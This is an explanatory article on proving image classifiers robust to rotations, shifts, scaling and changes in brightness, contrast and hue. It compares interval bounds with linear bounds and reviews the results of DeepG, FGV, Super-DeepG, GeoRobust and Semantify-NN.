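# Verifying neural networks against rotations, lighting changes, camera motion and generated images

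## What a perturbation set is and what a proof over one says

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a neural network behaves correctly. The network is often an image classifier, a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. Testing covers only the images that someone tried. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a set, which can contain infinitely many images. Much of the demand comes from industries that must certify their equipment. For example, Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want such proofs for networks that detect the runway during landing, as Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues explain in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026).

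A perturbation set is the set of inputs over which the property must hold. It usually contains every variant of one image that a stated change can produce, such as every copy of a photograph rotated by up to 10 degrees in either direction. The value of a proof depends on the set it covers, and for most of the field's history researchers used a set that is easy to define but hard to relate to anything that happens to a camera.

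### The Lp ball

Write an image $x$ as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The standard robustness property requires that every image $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ receive the same label as $x$. The distance is an Lp norm of the pixel-by-pixel difference,

$$\|x'-x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and the images within distance $\varepsilon$ make up the Lp ball around $x$. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists the three versions in common use: L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. An L∞ ball therefore lets every pixel drift up or down by as much as $\varepsilon$, independently of its neighbours. The radii are small. Among the test problems that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP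 2026)*, describe, those on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection use radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, or one to eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

The ball needs no model of the scene and applies to any network, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) notes that norms are convenient to implement and study. But a small movement in the picture can fall far outside the ball. If a sharp white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, shifts one pixel to the right on a black background, one pixel in each row turns from white to black and another from black to white, so 40 pixels change by the full amount. Most people would not notice the shift, yet the L2 distance is √40, about 6.3, and the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible value and about 32 times the radius of 8/255.

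A larger radius does not help either. An L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. At radius 1/2, the ball around any image contains the same uniform grey rectangle, so no classifier could satisfy the property for both a cat and a lorry. The L2 norm is little better. Among pairs of handwritten digits with different labels, Goodfellow lists a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart, about half the L2 distance produced by moving the stroke one pixel. A ball large enough to include the shift can therefore include images whose correct label has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats missing such a change as a failure in its own right.

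As an image shifts, its pixel-space distance from the original also soon stops growing. If the stroke is one pixel wide, a shift of ten pixels produces the same L0, L2 and L∞ distances as a shift of one. *On metrics robust to noise and deformations* (2021) plots this for a triangular signal of width 0.4, where the Lp distance levels off once the shift exceeds 0.4. No radius could then include moderate shifts and exclude large ones.

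The same mismatch appears in real photographs. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) measured the distance between every CIFAR-10 test image and a scaled, rotated and shifted copy of it, and found that none of the copies fell inside the usual balls around the originals. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the ball also contains changes people can see, such as speckle on a clean, even surface. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) attributes this partly to Lp norms weighing all pixels alike, although pixels on edges matter more to what people recognise.

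### The general form

A more flexible property starts from the change itself. It has the form

$$\text{for every } k \in B:\quad f(g(x,k)) \in Y.$$

Here $f$ is the network and $g$ is a transformation, a function that takes the image $x$ and a few parameters $k$, such as an angle, and returns the changed image. $B$ is the parameter range, the interval or box of parameter values that the proof covers, and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. The Lp ball is a special case in which $k$ is a pattern of noise, $g$ adds it to the image and $B$ limits its size. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, this noise has 784 independent parameters. A rotation has only one, so the rotated copies of the digit form a curve in the 784-dimensional space of images, while the ball extends in every direction.

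People choose $g$, $B$ and $Y$, and a verifier takes all three as given. Even for a plain rotation, defining $g$ requires a rule for pixels that land between grid points and another for the empty corners. For changes that no formula describes, $g$ may be a learned model that generates images. If $g$ misrepresents the camera, the proof is still valid, but it covers images that the camera will never produce.

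The range $B$ determines how much the proof covers. Engineers would like to take it from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. In practice, the verifier's limited precision and speed often force a much narrower range. A very wide range can also include images for which the original answer is no longer right.

For a classifier, $Y$ usually requires the label to stay the same, but other tasks need different requirements. In one object-detection problem that Ladner and colleagues describe, at least one predicted box must have the correct object label and a confidence above a threshold. A network could meet that requirement and still predict other boxes for objects that are not there.

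### From pixel bounds to a proof

A verifier cannot run the network on infinitely many images, so it computes with sets. Many image networks mostly alternate between weighted sums and an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value, then calculates step by step the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take.

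A toy example shows both the method and its main defect. Suppose an image has two pixels, and a bright dot slides from the right pixel to the left one as $k$ goes from 0 to 1. The left pixel has value $a = k$ and the right pixel $b = 1-k$. The network has two neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 - 0.5.$$

Let $y$ be the score of the right label minus the score of the only other label, so the network is correct whenever $y > 0$. The property is true because the two pixels always add up to 1, so $h_1 = 1$, and $h_2$ never exceeds 1. Therefore $y$ is always at least $2 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

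Interval propagation uses only the fact that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds $a+b$ between 0 and 2 and $a-b$ between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, $h_1$ could be as low as 0 and $h_2$ as high as 1, which gives only $y \ge -1.5$, so the proof fails.

Linear bounds keep the connection between the pixels by enclosing each pixel or neuron value between two linear functions of the parameters. In the example, the pixels are linear in $k$, so the verifier can compute $a+b = 1$ and $a-b = 2k-1$ exactly. If the input $z$ to a ReLU lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the straight line $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ is an upper bound on the ReLU's output. With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, this gives $h_2 \le k$, and therefore $y \ge 1.5-k \ge 0.5$.

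| Quantity | True values | Intervals | Linear bounds in $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | at most $k$ |
| lowest $y$ | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Result | property true | no proof | proved |

We can conclude little about the network from the interval method's failure. The method treated the pixels as independent, which enlarged the input set from a line segment to a full square. The square includes an all-black image, $a=b=0$, that no position of the dot can produce, and on this image $y$ really is −0.5. The property is therefore false over the square, so no calculation could prove it there, however precise. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, make the same objection to enclosing a change of camera angle in a large Lp ball. The ball may contain every image the change can produce,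 but it contains so many others that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything.

Pixel values do not change linearly as an image rotates, so the verifier bounds each pixel between two lines, $\underline{A}k+\underline{B}$ below and $\overline{A}k+\overline{B}$ above. These bounds also allow some images that no rotation can produce. Cohen and colleagues note that the interval method is the special case in which both slopes are zero.

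Another remedy is to cut the parameter range into pieces and prove the property on each. If $k$ runs only from 0.8 to 1, the intervals give $a+b \ge 0.8$ and $a-b \le 1$, hence $y \ge 0.1$. Five pieces of width 0.2 are enough to prove the whole example with intervals alone. Cohen and colleagues call such splitting very effective, and it suits transformations with one or two parameters. But the number of pieces grows quickly with more parameters. Five pieces along each of six parameters make 15,625 boxes, and for hundreds of independent pixels the approach is infeasible.

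Both methods in the example are sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved. A sound verifier can still fail to reach an answer, as the interval method did. A complete verifier also settles every property eventually, with either a proof or a counterexample. It typically does this by branch and bound, splitting the problem wherever its bounds are too loose. In the toy network, it can split at $k=0.5$, where $a-b$ changes sign. The ReLU on each side is then exactly 0 or exactly $z$, so the approximation error vanishes.

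However, a complete verifier is complete only for the set it is given. Given the square instead of the segment, it would return the black image as a counterexample. That counterexample would be valid for the square, even though the network handles every position of the dot correctly.

Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 test problems in 2026. These included all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for changes that ranged from one pixel to every pixel. Small vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism also found in language models, remain harder. One tool claimed proofs for all 200 problems and the next best managed 123, but the set has hardly any false properties that would expose a mistaken claim.

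### Proofs, statistical certificates and failed searches

The results so far are deterministic proofs, meaning that if the verifier is sound, the property holds for every $k$ in $B$. However, many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a result very close to the boundary can change depending on how the numbers are rounded.

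Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the property over the whole perturbation set. Some papers exclude misclassified images from the count, which raises the figure. One CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 problems classified 83.54 per cent of test images correctly. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the leading verifier proved robustness at radius 2/255 for 66.04 per cent and ran out of time on 6.58 per cent. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent.

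A statistical certificate has a stated chance of being wrong, but the method can handle larger networks. The simplest version tests parameter values drawn at random. If 3,000 random angles from $B$ all give the right label, then with 95 per cent confidence the network fails on less than 0.1 per cent of the range. It could still fail on every angle in a narrow band. Randomised smoothing, a more elaborate version, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Cohen and colleagues chose not to use smoothing for their runway work because they require deterministic guarantees. For a very large network, though, a statistical certificate may be the only kind available.

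Falsification is a search for an input that violates the property. If the search finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input, but a failed search doesn't prove that the property holds. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states that the accuracy a network retains under attack is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and that a stronger attack would lower that bound.

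Failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, refines the most promising ones and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, and Ladner and colleagues counted two of the tool's answers as incorrect on one set of 21 problems.

Searches are also less dependable for some perturbation sets than for others. Most attacks on Lp balls follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the network's loss most. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that state-of-the-art classifiers were vulnerable to rotations and translations, but that gradient methods could not reliably find the worst ones, as they can for Lp balls. When only one angle varies,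 one can instead test a fine grid of values, but a proof must also cover every angle between the grid points.

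## Rotating, scaling and shifting an image: DeepG and its successors

Rotation, scaling, shearing (which slants the image) and shifting all have exact formulas, which makes them obvious replacements for the Lp ball. The main obstacle is that each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle or other parameter changes. The methods differ mainly in how they enclose that curve and how finely they divide the parameter range.

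### How a rotated pixel gets its value

Software builds a rotated image one output pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's position $(x,y)$, measured from the centre of the image, and applies the inverse transformation to find the point of the original image that ends up there. For a clockwise rotation by an angle $\varphi$, that point is

$$x' = x\cos\varphi - y\sin\varphi,\qquad y' = x\sin\varphi + y\cos\varphi.$$

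The point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it, with more weight on the nearer ones. If the point lies a fraction $s$ of the way across the square formed by these pixels and a fraction $t$ of the way up, the new value is

$$(1-s)(1-t)\,p_{00} + s(1-t)\,p_{10} + (1-s)t\,p_{01} + st\,p_{11}.$$

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a handwritten digit from MNIST. They place the pixels at odd coordinates, two units apart, and follow the pixel at (5, 1). For a rotation of 45 degrees (π/4), the inverse transformation maps it to (2√2, 3√2), about (2.83, 4.24). The surrounding pixels are (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (3, 5), with weights of about 3, 35, 5 and 57 per cent, and their weighted average is 0.30.

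As the angle grows from 0 to 45 degrees, the source point moves along an arc, so $s$ and $t$ both contain sines and cosines, and the formula multiplies $s$ and $t$ together. The set of four surrounding pixels changes at about 25 degrees and again at about 43, and the slope of the pixel's value can jump at each change. The pixel's value therefore follows a curve with kinks, and this curve is different for every pixel in the image.

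### Why intervals lose so much

An earlier method for rotations applied interval arithmetic to each of these operations in turn. For the pixel at (5, 1) and angles from 0 to 45 degrees, this gives $x'$ between 2.83 and 5 and $y'$ between 0.71 and 4.54. The real source points lie on an arc, but as with the sliding dot, the intervals cover a full rectangle containing it.

Interpolation then loses more precision. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, give the example of a 3-by-3 image scaled by up to 2 per cent either way. The top-left pixel has the value 0.55 and the pixels next to it are slightly darker. Because interpolation takes an average, no scaling can make the corner brighter than 0.55. But the upper bound computed with intervals is 0.57, because interval arithmetic allows the corner's weight to be 1 while its neighbours' weights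 are also at their highest. The true range is about 0.53 to 0.55, and the computed range is roughly twice as wide.

Linear bounds on each operation reduce the problem but don't remove it. Balunović and colleagues used such bounds to build a stronger baseline than plain intervals for comparison with their own system, DeepG. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, plain intervals proved none of the images robust, the linear bounds proved 14 per cent, and DeepG proved 90 per cent.

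### DeepG in three steps

DeepG treats the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as one function $G(\varphi)$ and bounds only the final result, so errors cannot build up from step to step. It calculates the lower bound as follows, and the upper bound in the same way.

First, DeepG samples some angles $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_N$ and finds the line that lies as close as possible below the sampled values:

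$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(G(\varphi_i)-(w\varphi_i+b)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\varphi_i+b\le G(\varphi_i)\ \text{for every } i.$$

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves exactly. In the example, the pixel values at the five sampled angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line is $1.07-0.9\varphi$, which passes through the first and last samples. It is not yet a valid bound, because at 45 degrees its height is 0.36, while the pixel's real value is 0.30.

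DeepG next needs to know how far the line rises above the curve anywhere in the range, so it looks for the maximum of

$$v(\varphi) = 1.07 - 0.9\varphi - G(\varphi).$$

The maximum may lie between two samples, so DeepG computes a Lipschitz bound, a number that the slope of $v$ never exceeds. If $v$ equals 0.02 at the centre of an interval of width 0.02 and its slope is at most 2, then $v$ cannot exceed 0.04 in that interval. The algorithm computes such an upper bound for every interval, splits the interval with the highest one, and repeats until the highest upper bound is within a chosen tolerance of the largest value found. DeepG uses interval arithmetic to bound the slope, and a loose slope bound only means that the algorithm has to split more intervals.

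Finally, DeepG lowers the line. In the example the violation is 0.08 and the tolerance 0.02, so the sound bound is

$$1.07 - 0.08 - 0.02 - 0.9\varphi = 0.97 - 0.9\varphi.$$

At 45 degrees this gives 0.26, which is below 0.30. The system repeats the calculation for every pixel, then passes the bounds to DeepPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds through the network's layers.

Balunović and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the bounds approach the tightest possible pair of lines to within the tolerance. In practice the tolerance matters more than the number of samples. On a test that combined rotation with scaling, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1 gave proofs for 54.8 per cent of images. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 raised this to 96.5 per cent and added only a tenth of a second. With 10,000 samples and a far smaller tolerance, the share rose to 98.2 per cent,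 but the bounds took 46 seconds to compute.

### What DeepG proved

The main experiments used 100 random test images each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks were small, with 9,618 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. Balunović and colleagues trained each network on transformed images and on images with adversarial noise. They also tried 100 random transformations of every image to look for failures. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

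| Images and changes | Attack succeeded | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation ±30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST: shift ±2 pixels in each direction | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| MNIST: scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST: scaling ±20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
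| CIFAR-10: rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10: scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 54.4 |

These percentages count only the images that the network classified correctly before any change. The two figures of 87.8 per cent therefore correspond to different shares of all the images. On MNIST, the network classified 98 of the 100 images correctly and DeepG certified 86 of them, so certified accuracy was 86 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the network classified only 74 of the 100 correctly and DeepG certified 65 of them, so certified accuracy was 65 per cent.

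The attack column shows how many images remain undecided, meaning neither proved nor broken. For the CIFAR-10 rotation, random attacks broke 8 of the 74 images and left only one undecided, so most of the shortfall there comes from real failures of the network. On MNIST the attacks broke nothing, so all 12 unproved images are undecided, and for the four-way combination the undecided share is 66 per cent. The low figure of 34 per cent may therefore reflect loose bounds rather than a fragile network. The method does not check whether a digit turned by 30 degrees is still the same digit.

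Training has a large effect on these results. For shifts of up to two pixels, DeepG proved an MNIST network with ordinary training robust on only 12 per cent of images. Adding shifted images to the training set raised this to 46.5 per cent, and adding adversarial noise as well raised it to 77 per cent. Balunović and colleagues attribute the benefit of noise to the gap between the lower and upper linear bounds. The verifier treats this gap as noise on the pixel, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to prove robust.

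They also tried two larger CIFAR-10 networks on rotations of up to 2 degrees either way. On one with 312,000 neurons and 83.8 per cent accuracy, DeepG proved robustness for 91.1 per cent of the correctly classified images, compared with 1.3 per cent using intervals. Each image took nearly nine minutes. Computing the pixel bounds took only about 25 seconds of that, and the rest went on propagating them through the network. On the other network, which had 558,000 neurons, DeepG proved robustness for 82.2 per cent of the correctly classified images. But that network's accuracy was only 40.2 per cent, so the proofs cover well under half of all test images.

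### More lines, or more pieces

A single line on each side cannot follow a bend. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use several lines per side, a method known as PWL. The lower bound is the highest of $q$ lines at each parameter value, and the upper bound is the lowest of $q$ lines:

$$\max_{j}\,(\underline{w}_j k+\underline{b}_j)\ \le\ G(k)\ \le\ \min_{j}\,(\overline{w}_j k+\overline{b}_j).$$

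In the example above, the pixel's value falls slowly and then steeply. A single upper line has to pass above the bend, which leaves a wide gap at the ends. Two lines, one nearly flat and one steep, stay much closer to the curve. Extra lines don't help on the lower side of this curve, because the verifiers that Batten and colleagues use require the region between the bounds to be convex (without dents), and no convex region can follow the curve more closely from below than one bounded by a single straight line.

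To fit the lines, PWL divides the parameter range into $q$ parts and solves one linear program for each. Each program fits a line as closely as possible to the samples in its part, while keeping the line below the samples across the whole range. Lipschitz optimisation then corrects the lines, as in DeepG. Batten and colleagues report that PWL settles up to 32 per cent more verification problems than earlier methods. On the MNIST rotation of 30 degrees, it verified 91 of the 98 images, five more than DeepG. However, its verifier needs more computation because it must solve optimisation problems with whole-number variables. Cohen and colleagues consider this hard to extend to large networks.

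The alternative is to keep simple bounds and cut the range into more pieces. Where the curve is smooth, the gap between the best pair of lines shrinks with the square of the piece's width, because a short stretch of curve is nearly straight. Halving the width therefore cuts the gap to a quarter. With intervals it only halves the gap, because an interval has to cover the pixel's whole rise or fall. Intervals therefore need far more pieces to be equally tight.

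Yang and colleagues accept that and make each piece require very little computation. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) can compute the interpolation weights once and reuse them for thousands of images, because the weights depend only on the transformation and the image size. Typically more than 99 per cent of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the others. It then applies interval propagation to the network on a graphics processor (GPU), which handles many pieces and images at the same time.

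Intervals this simple would prove little about an ordinary network, so Yang and colleagues also train networks to suit them. Their method, Certified Geometric Training or CGT, minimises

$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(g(x,k)),y\big)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(g(x,[k-\nu,k+\nu])),y\big).$$

Here $\ell$ measures the classification error and $y$ is the correct label. The first term is the error on one randomly transformed image. The second is the error in the worst case, $\hat f$, that the intervals allow over a small range around the same parameters. Each batch of images uses a new random $k$, so that training covers the full range. The weight $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0.5 so that the network learns the task before it learns to satisfy the verifier.

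The verifier was fast enough to test all 10,000 images of a collection instead of 100, with misclassified images counted as failures. CGT and FGV reached a certified accuracy of 94.2 per cent for MNIST rotations of 30 degrees, against 86 per cent for DeepG and its network. They reached 92.6 per cent for the four-way combination, on which DeepG proved 34 per cent. The gain was less consistent on CIFAR-10. For rotations of 10 degrees, certified accuracy was 63.2 per cent against DeepG's 65, although ordinary accuracy rose from 71.2 to 80.5 per cent. Verifying an MNIST rotation took less than half a millisecond per image instead of 19 seconds, about 42,600 times faster.

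The comparison changes the network and the verifier together, so it doesn't show that FGV is the better verifier. To test the verifier separately, Cohen and colleagues ran FGV on DeepG's CIFAR-10 network. It verified at most 23 per cent of the images, whereas DeepG had verified 65 per cent. Even using ten million pieces per image didn't help. In exact arithmetic, using ever finer pieces would eventually verify every image on which the network is robust with some margin, so rounding error may be preventing further improvement.

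Yang and colleagues also tested a network that predicts a steering angle from a road photograph. The images measured 66 by 200 pixels, much larger than those of CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, the bounds for a normally trained network were useless because they allowed any steering angle within 90 degrees to the left or right. After CGT, the certified range was on average 5.43 degrees wide, and the network's ordinary error fell from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees. A common training technique called dropout gave an even lower error of 4.85 degrees, but its certified range was 178 degrees wide.

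### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA published Super-DeepG in April 2026. It keeps DeepG's linear bounds but replaces the slow steps with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The best line below a set of samples always touches at least one of them, since otherwise raising it would improve the fit. Super-DeepG therefore takes each sample in turn as a pivot, tilts a line around it as far as possible without rising above any other sample, and keeps the line with the smallest average gap. In the example, a line through the first sample can have a slope no greater than −0.9 without rising above the last one. This gives $1.07-0.9\varphi$ again, without a linear program. Ten samples were enough, and the researchers saw no major improvement with more.

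For the correction, Super-DeepG gives up the step-by-step search and divides the range into $N$ equal cells from the start. It computes the gap between the curve and the line at the centre of every cell, takes the smallest, and subtracts the most that the gap could fall within half a cell. If $L$ is the Lipschitz bound and $r$ the gap, the amount to add to the lower line is

$$\delta = \min_i\, r(c_i) - \frac{L\,(k_{\max}-k_{\min})}{2N},$$

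where $c_i$ is the centre of cell $i$. A negative $\delta$ lowers the line. To guarantee a correction as precise as DeepG's at tolerance $\varepsilon$, $N$ must be at least $L(k_{\max}-k_{\min})/2\varepsilon$.

Super-DeepG's speed makes it practical to split the range into more pieces. With the 60-degree MNIST range split into 6-degree pieces, Super-DeepG proved the same 86 images as DeepG. With 1-degree pieces, it proved all 98 that the network classified correctly, seven more than PWL had proved with tighter bounds but wider pieces. DeepG also proved 98 with 1-degree pieces, but it took 211 seconds per image compared with 0.40 for Super-DeepG, a 526-fold speed-up. For the CIFAR-10 rotation with equal settings, the speed-up was about 315-fold.

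Part of the difference comes from the hardware. Cohen and colleagues ran Super-DeepG on a GPU and DeepG, which has no GPU support, on an older 20-core processor. They acknowledge that their DeepG times are slower than the original ones. A user with a GPU gets the whole benefit, but the figure does not isolate the effect of the new formulas.

Super-DeepG and FGV perform about equally on CIFAR-10 networks trained with CGT. Super-DeepG proved 63.1 per cent with 1,600 pieces and FGV proved 63.2 per cent with 100,000, each in about a second per image. Super-DeepG has a clearer advantage on networks without such training, which matters to a company that wants to certify a network it already has.

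The largest images in these tests come from TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories. Cohen and colleagues took a network from the 2024 verification competition that had no special geometric training and classified 59 of the first 100 test images correctly. For rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, they proved that the classification holds for 18 of those 59 images, less than a third, at 3.7 seconds each. FGV proved 10 before it ran out of memory. The two methods were nearly level for 2 per cent scaling, at 36 against 35, and for 2 per cent shearing, at 48 against 47.

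The computation also still grows rapidly with the number of parameters. With $d$ parameters, dividing each range into $N$ parts makes $N^d$ cells. The 250 cells that suffice for one angle become 62,500 for two parameters and about 15.6 million for three, and the calculation repeats for every piece of the range. The number of pieces grows in the same way. FGV used 240 for the MNIST rotation, 6,400 for shifts in two directions and 16,384 for a combination of five small changes. In that combination, Yang and colleagues did not split the ranges for contrast and brightness. Cutting each of those into ten parts would have raised the total to about 1.6 million. The mathematics of Super-DeepG covers combined transformations, but its reported tests apply one transformation at a time, and only the shifts have two parameters.

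The tests also cover only classifiers. Cohen and colleagues name object detection, which their runway work requires, as the next step. A digitally rotated photograph also differs from one taken with a tilted camera. Digital rotation leaves empty corners, which these methods fill with black by default, where a real camera would show more of the scene. Moving the camera to a new position also changes the perspective in a way that no combination of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting can fully reproduce.

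### ImageNet networks, without a sound bound

None of these methods has produced results on ImageNet classifiers with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) handles such classifiers with GeoRobust, a tool that treats the network as a black box, so the number of neurons and the type of architecture hardly matter. GeoRobust runs the network on transformed images and searches for the transformation parameters that give the lowest margin, meaning the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. It divides the box of transformation parameters into thirds, tests the centres, and concentrates on the boxes that look most likely to contain the minimum.

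GeoRobust reports an image as verified if its estimated lower bound on the margin is positive:

$$m^* = m(c) - \hat K\,\sigma.$$

Here $m(c)$ is the lowest margin found, at the centre $c$ of some box, $\sigma$ is a measure of that box's size and $\hat K$ is the steepest slope between any points tested so far. DeepG's Lipschitz bound is a proven limit on the slope, but the true slope may be larger than $\hat K$, so GeoRobust's bound is not sound. For example, if the margin is 1 at every tested point but drops below zero in a narrow gap between them, $\hat K$ is 0, the estimate is 1, and GeoRobust reports the image as verified. Wang and colleagues note that the estimate keeps changing after the search has found its minimum, as the search finds steeper slopes.

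They do prove that the search eventually reaches the true minimum if the network is Lipschitz continuous. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $(T+1)^{-1/n}$ after $T$ rounds with $n$ parameters, so halving it takes roughly twice as many rounds with one parameter and 16 times as many with four. But without the true Lipschitz constant, nobody can tell when the search has run for enough rounds.

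In five tests with one parameter on MNIST and CIFAR-10, GeoRobust's verified accuracy matched that of a grid search. This is good evidence that it finds the worst case, though a grid search can also miss a narrow range of parameter values that fool the network. Wang and colleagues also compared 18 ImageNet classifiers under combined rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10 per cent. The best, a large vision transformer called BEiT, had an accuracy of 85.6 per cent on unchanged images. Its accuracy fell to 65.6 per cent under attack, and its verified accuracy was 58.2 per cent. For Swin, another transformer, the figures were 80.2, 34.6 and 13.2 per cent. The accuracy under attack is based on actual images that fool the network, while the verified accuracy depends on the estimated slope.

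*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) reduces the computation needed to handle several parameters by searching along a single space-filling curve through the parameter box, which makes the search one-dimensional. The method, H²V, also estimates the constant on which its lower bound depends. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search could in theory settle on a local minimum and give an incorrect robustness result, and they describe the method as validation. Cohen and colleagues class it as unsound and exclude it, along with randomised smoothing.

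## Changing light, colour and focus

A brighter exposure changes the value of every pixel but not its position, so it needs no interpolation. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) uses formulas for light and colour to build Semantify-NN, a tool that writes the change as extra network layers in front of the classifier. The combined network takes the parameters of the change as its input instead of an image. An ordinary verifier for Lp balls can then treat a range of these parameters as a very small ball.

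### Brightness and contrast as a layer

A contrast adjustment multiplies every pixel value by a number $a$, and a brightness adjustment adds a number $b$. Values below 0 or above 1 are clipped:

$$x_i' = \min(\max(a x_i + b,\,0),\,1).$$

In an ordinary network the image varies and the weights stay fixed. Here the photograph stays fixed while $a$ and $b$ vary, so the pixel value $x_i$ becomes a weight. The sum $z = a x_i + b$ is then a weighted sum of two inputs, with weights $x_i$ and 1, and two ReLUs do the clipping:

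$$x_i' = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1).$$

For example, if $z$ is 1.2, this gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. The layer reproduces the adjustment exactly, whereas the methods for rotation have to enclose each pixel's curve between lines.

If $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between −0.1 and 0.1, a pixel of value 0.5 can take any value from 0.35 to 0.65. This is an interval, as in an L∞ ball, but the pixels can't vary independently. If $a$ stays at 1 and this pixel rises to 0.55, $b$ must be 0.05, which fixes every other pixel in the image. If $a$ varies too, two unclipped pixels with different original values determine both numbers. The possible images therefore form a two-dimensional surface, even though a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

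An L∞ ball that contains this sheet can be very large. If an image has a white pixel, which can fall from 1 to 0.8, the radius must be at least 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. The ball also contains images in which one grey pixel brightens by 0.2 while an identical pixel beside it darkens by 0.2. No choice of $a$ and $b$ can produce these images, because $a$ and $b$ change identical pixels by the same amount.

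The extra layer helps only if the verifier keeps track of the shared parameters. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) proves that for a brightness shift, interval bound propagation gives the composed network exactly the same bounds as the whole L∞ ball. This is the same problem as in the sliding dot example. Semantify-NN therefore relies on verifiers that propagate linear bounds.

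*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes a classifier that is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. For brightness, the opposite result would be impossible at equal sizes, because every shift of up to $\delta$ lies inside the L∞ ball of radius $\delta$. A network that withstands all noise in that ball therefore also withstands the shift.

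### Why hue is harder

Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel. Semantify-NN numbers the wheel from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60 degrees, and writes each colour channel of a pixel as $m + d\,\phi(h+\epsilon)$. Here $h$ is the pixel's original hue and $\epsilon$ is the shift. The constants $m$ and $d$ depend on the pixel's lightness and saturation (how vivid its colour is). For the red channel,

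$$\phi_R(h) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-5).$$

As hue increases from 0 degrees, red stays at full strength up to 60, falls to zero by 120, stays there until 240 and returns to full strength by 300. Green and blue follow the same pattern, shifted along the hue scale. A ReLU layer can represent these graphs exactly, but each has four bends. Each pixel starts from its own hue, so different pixels reach the bends at different values of $\epsilon$.

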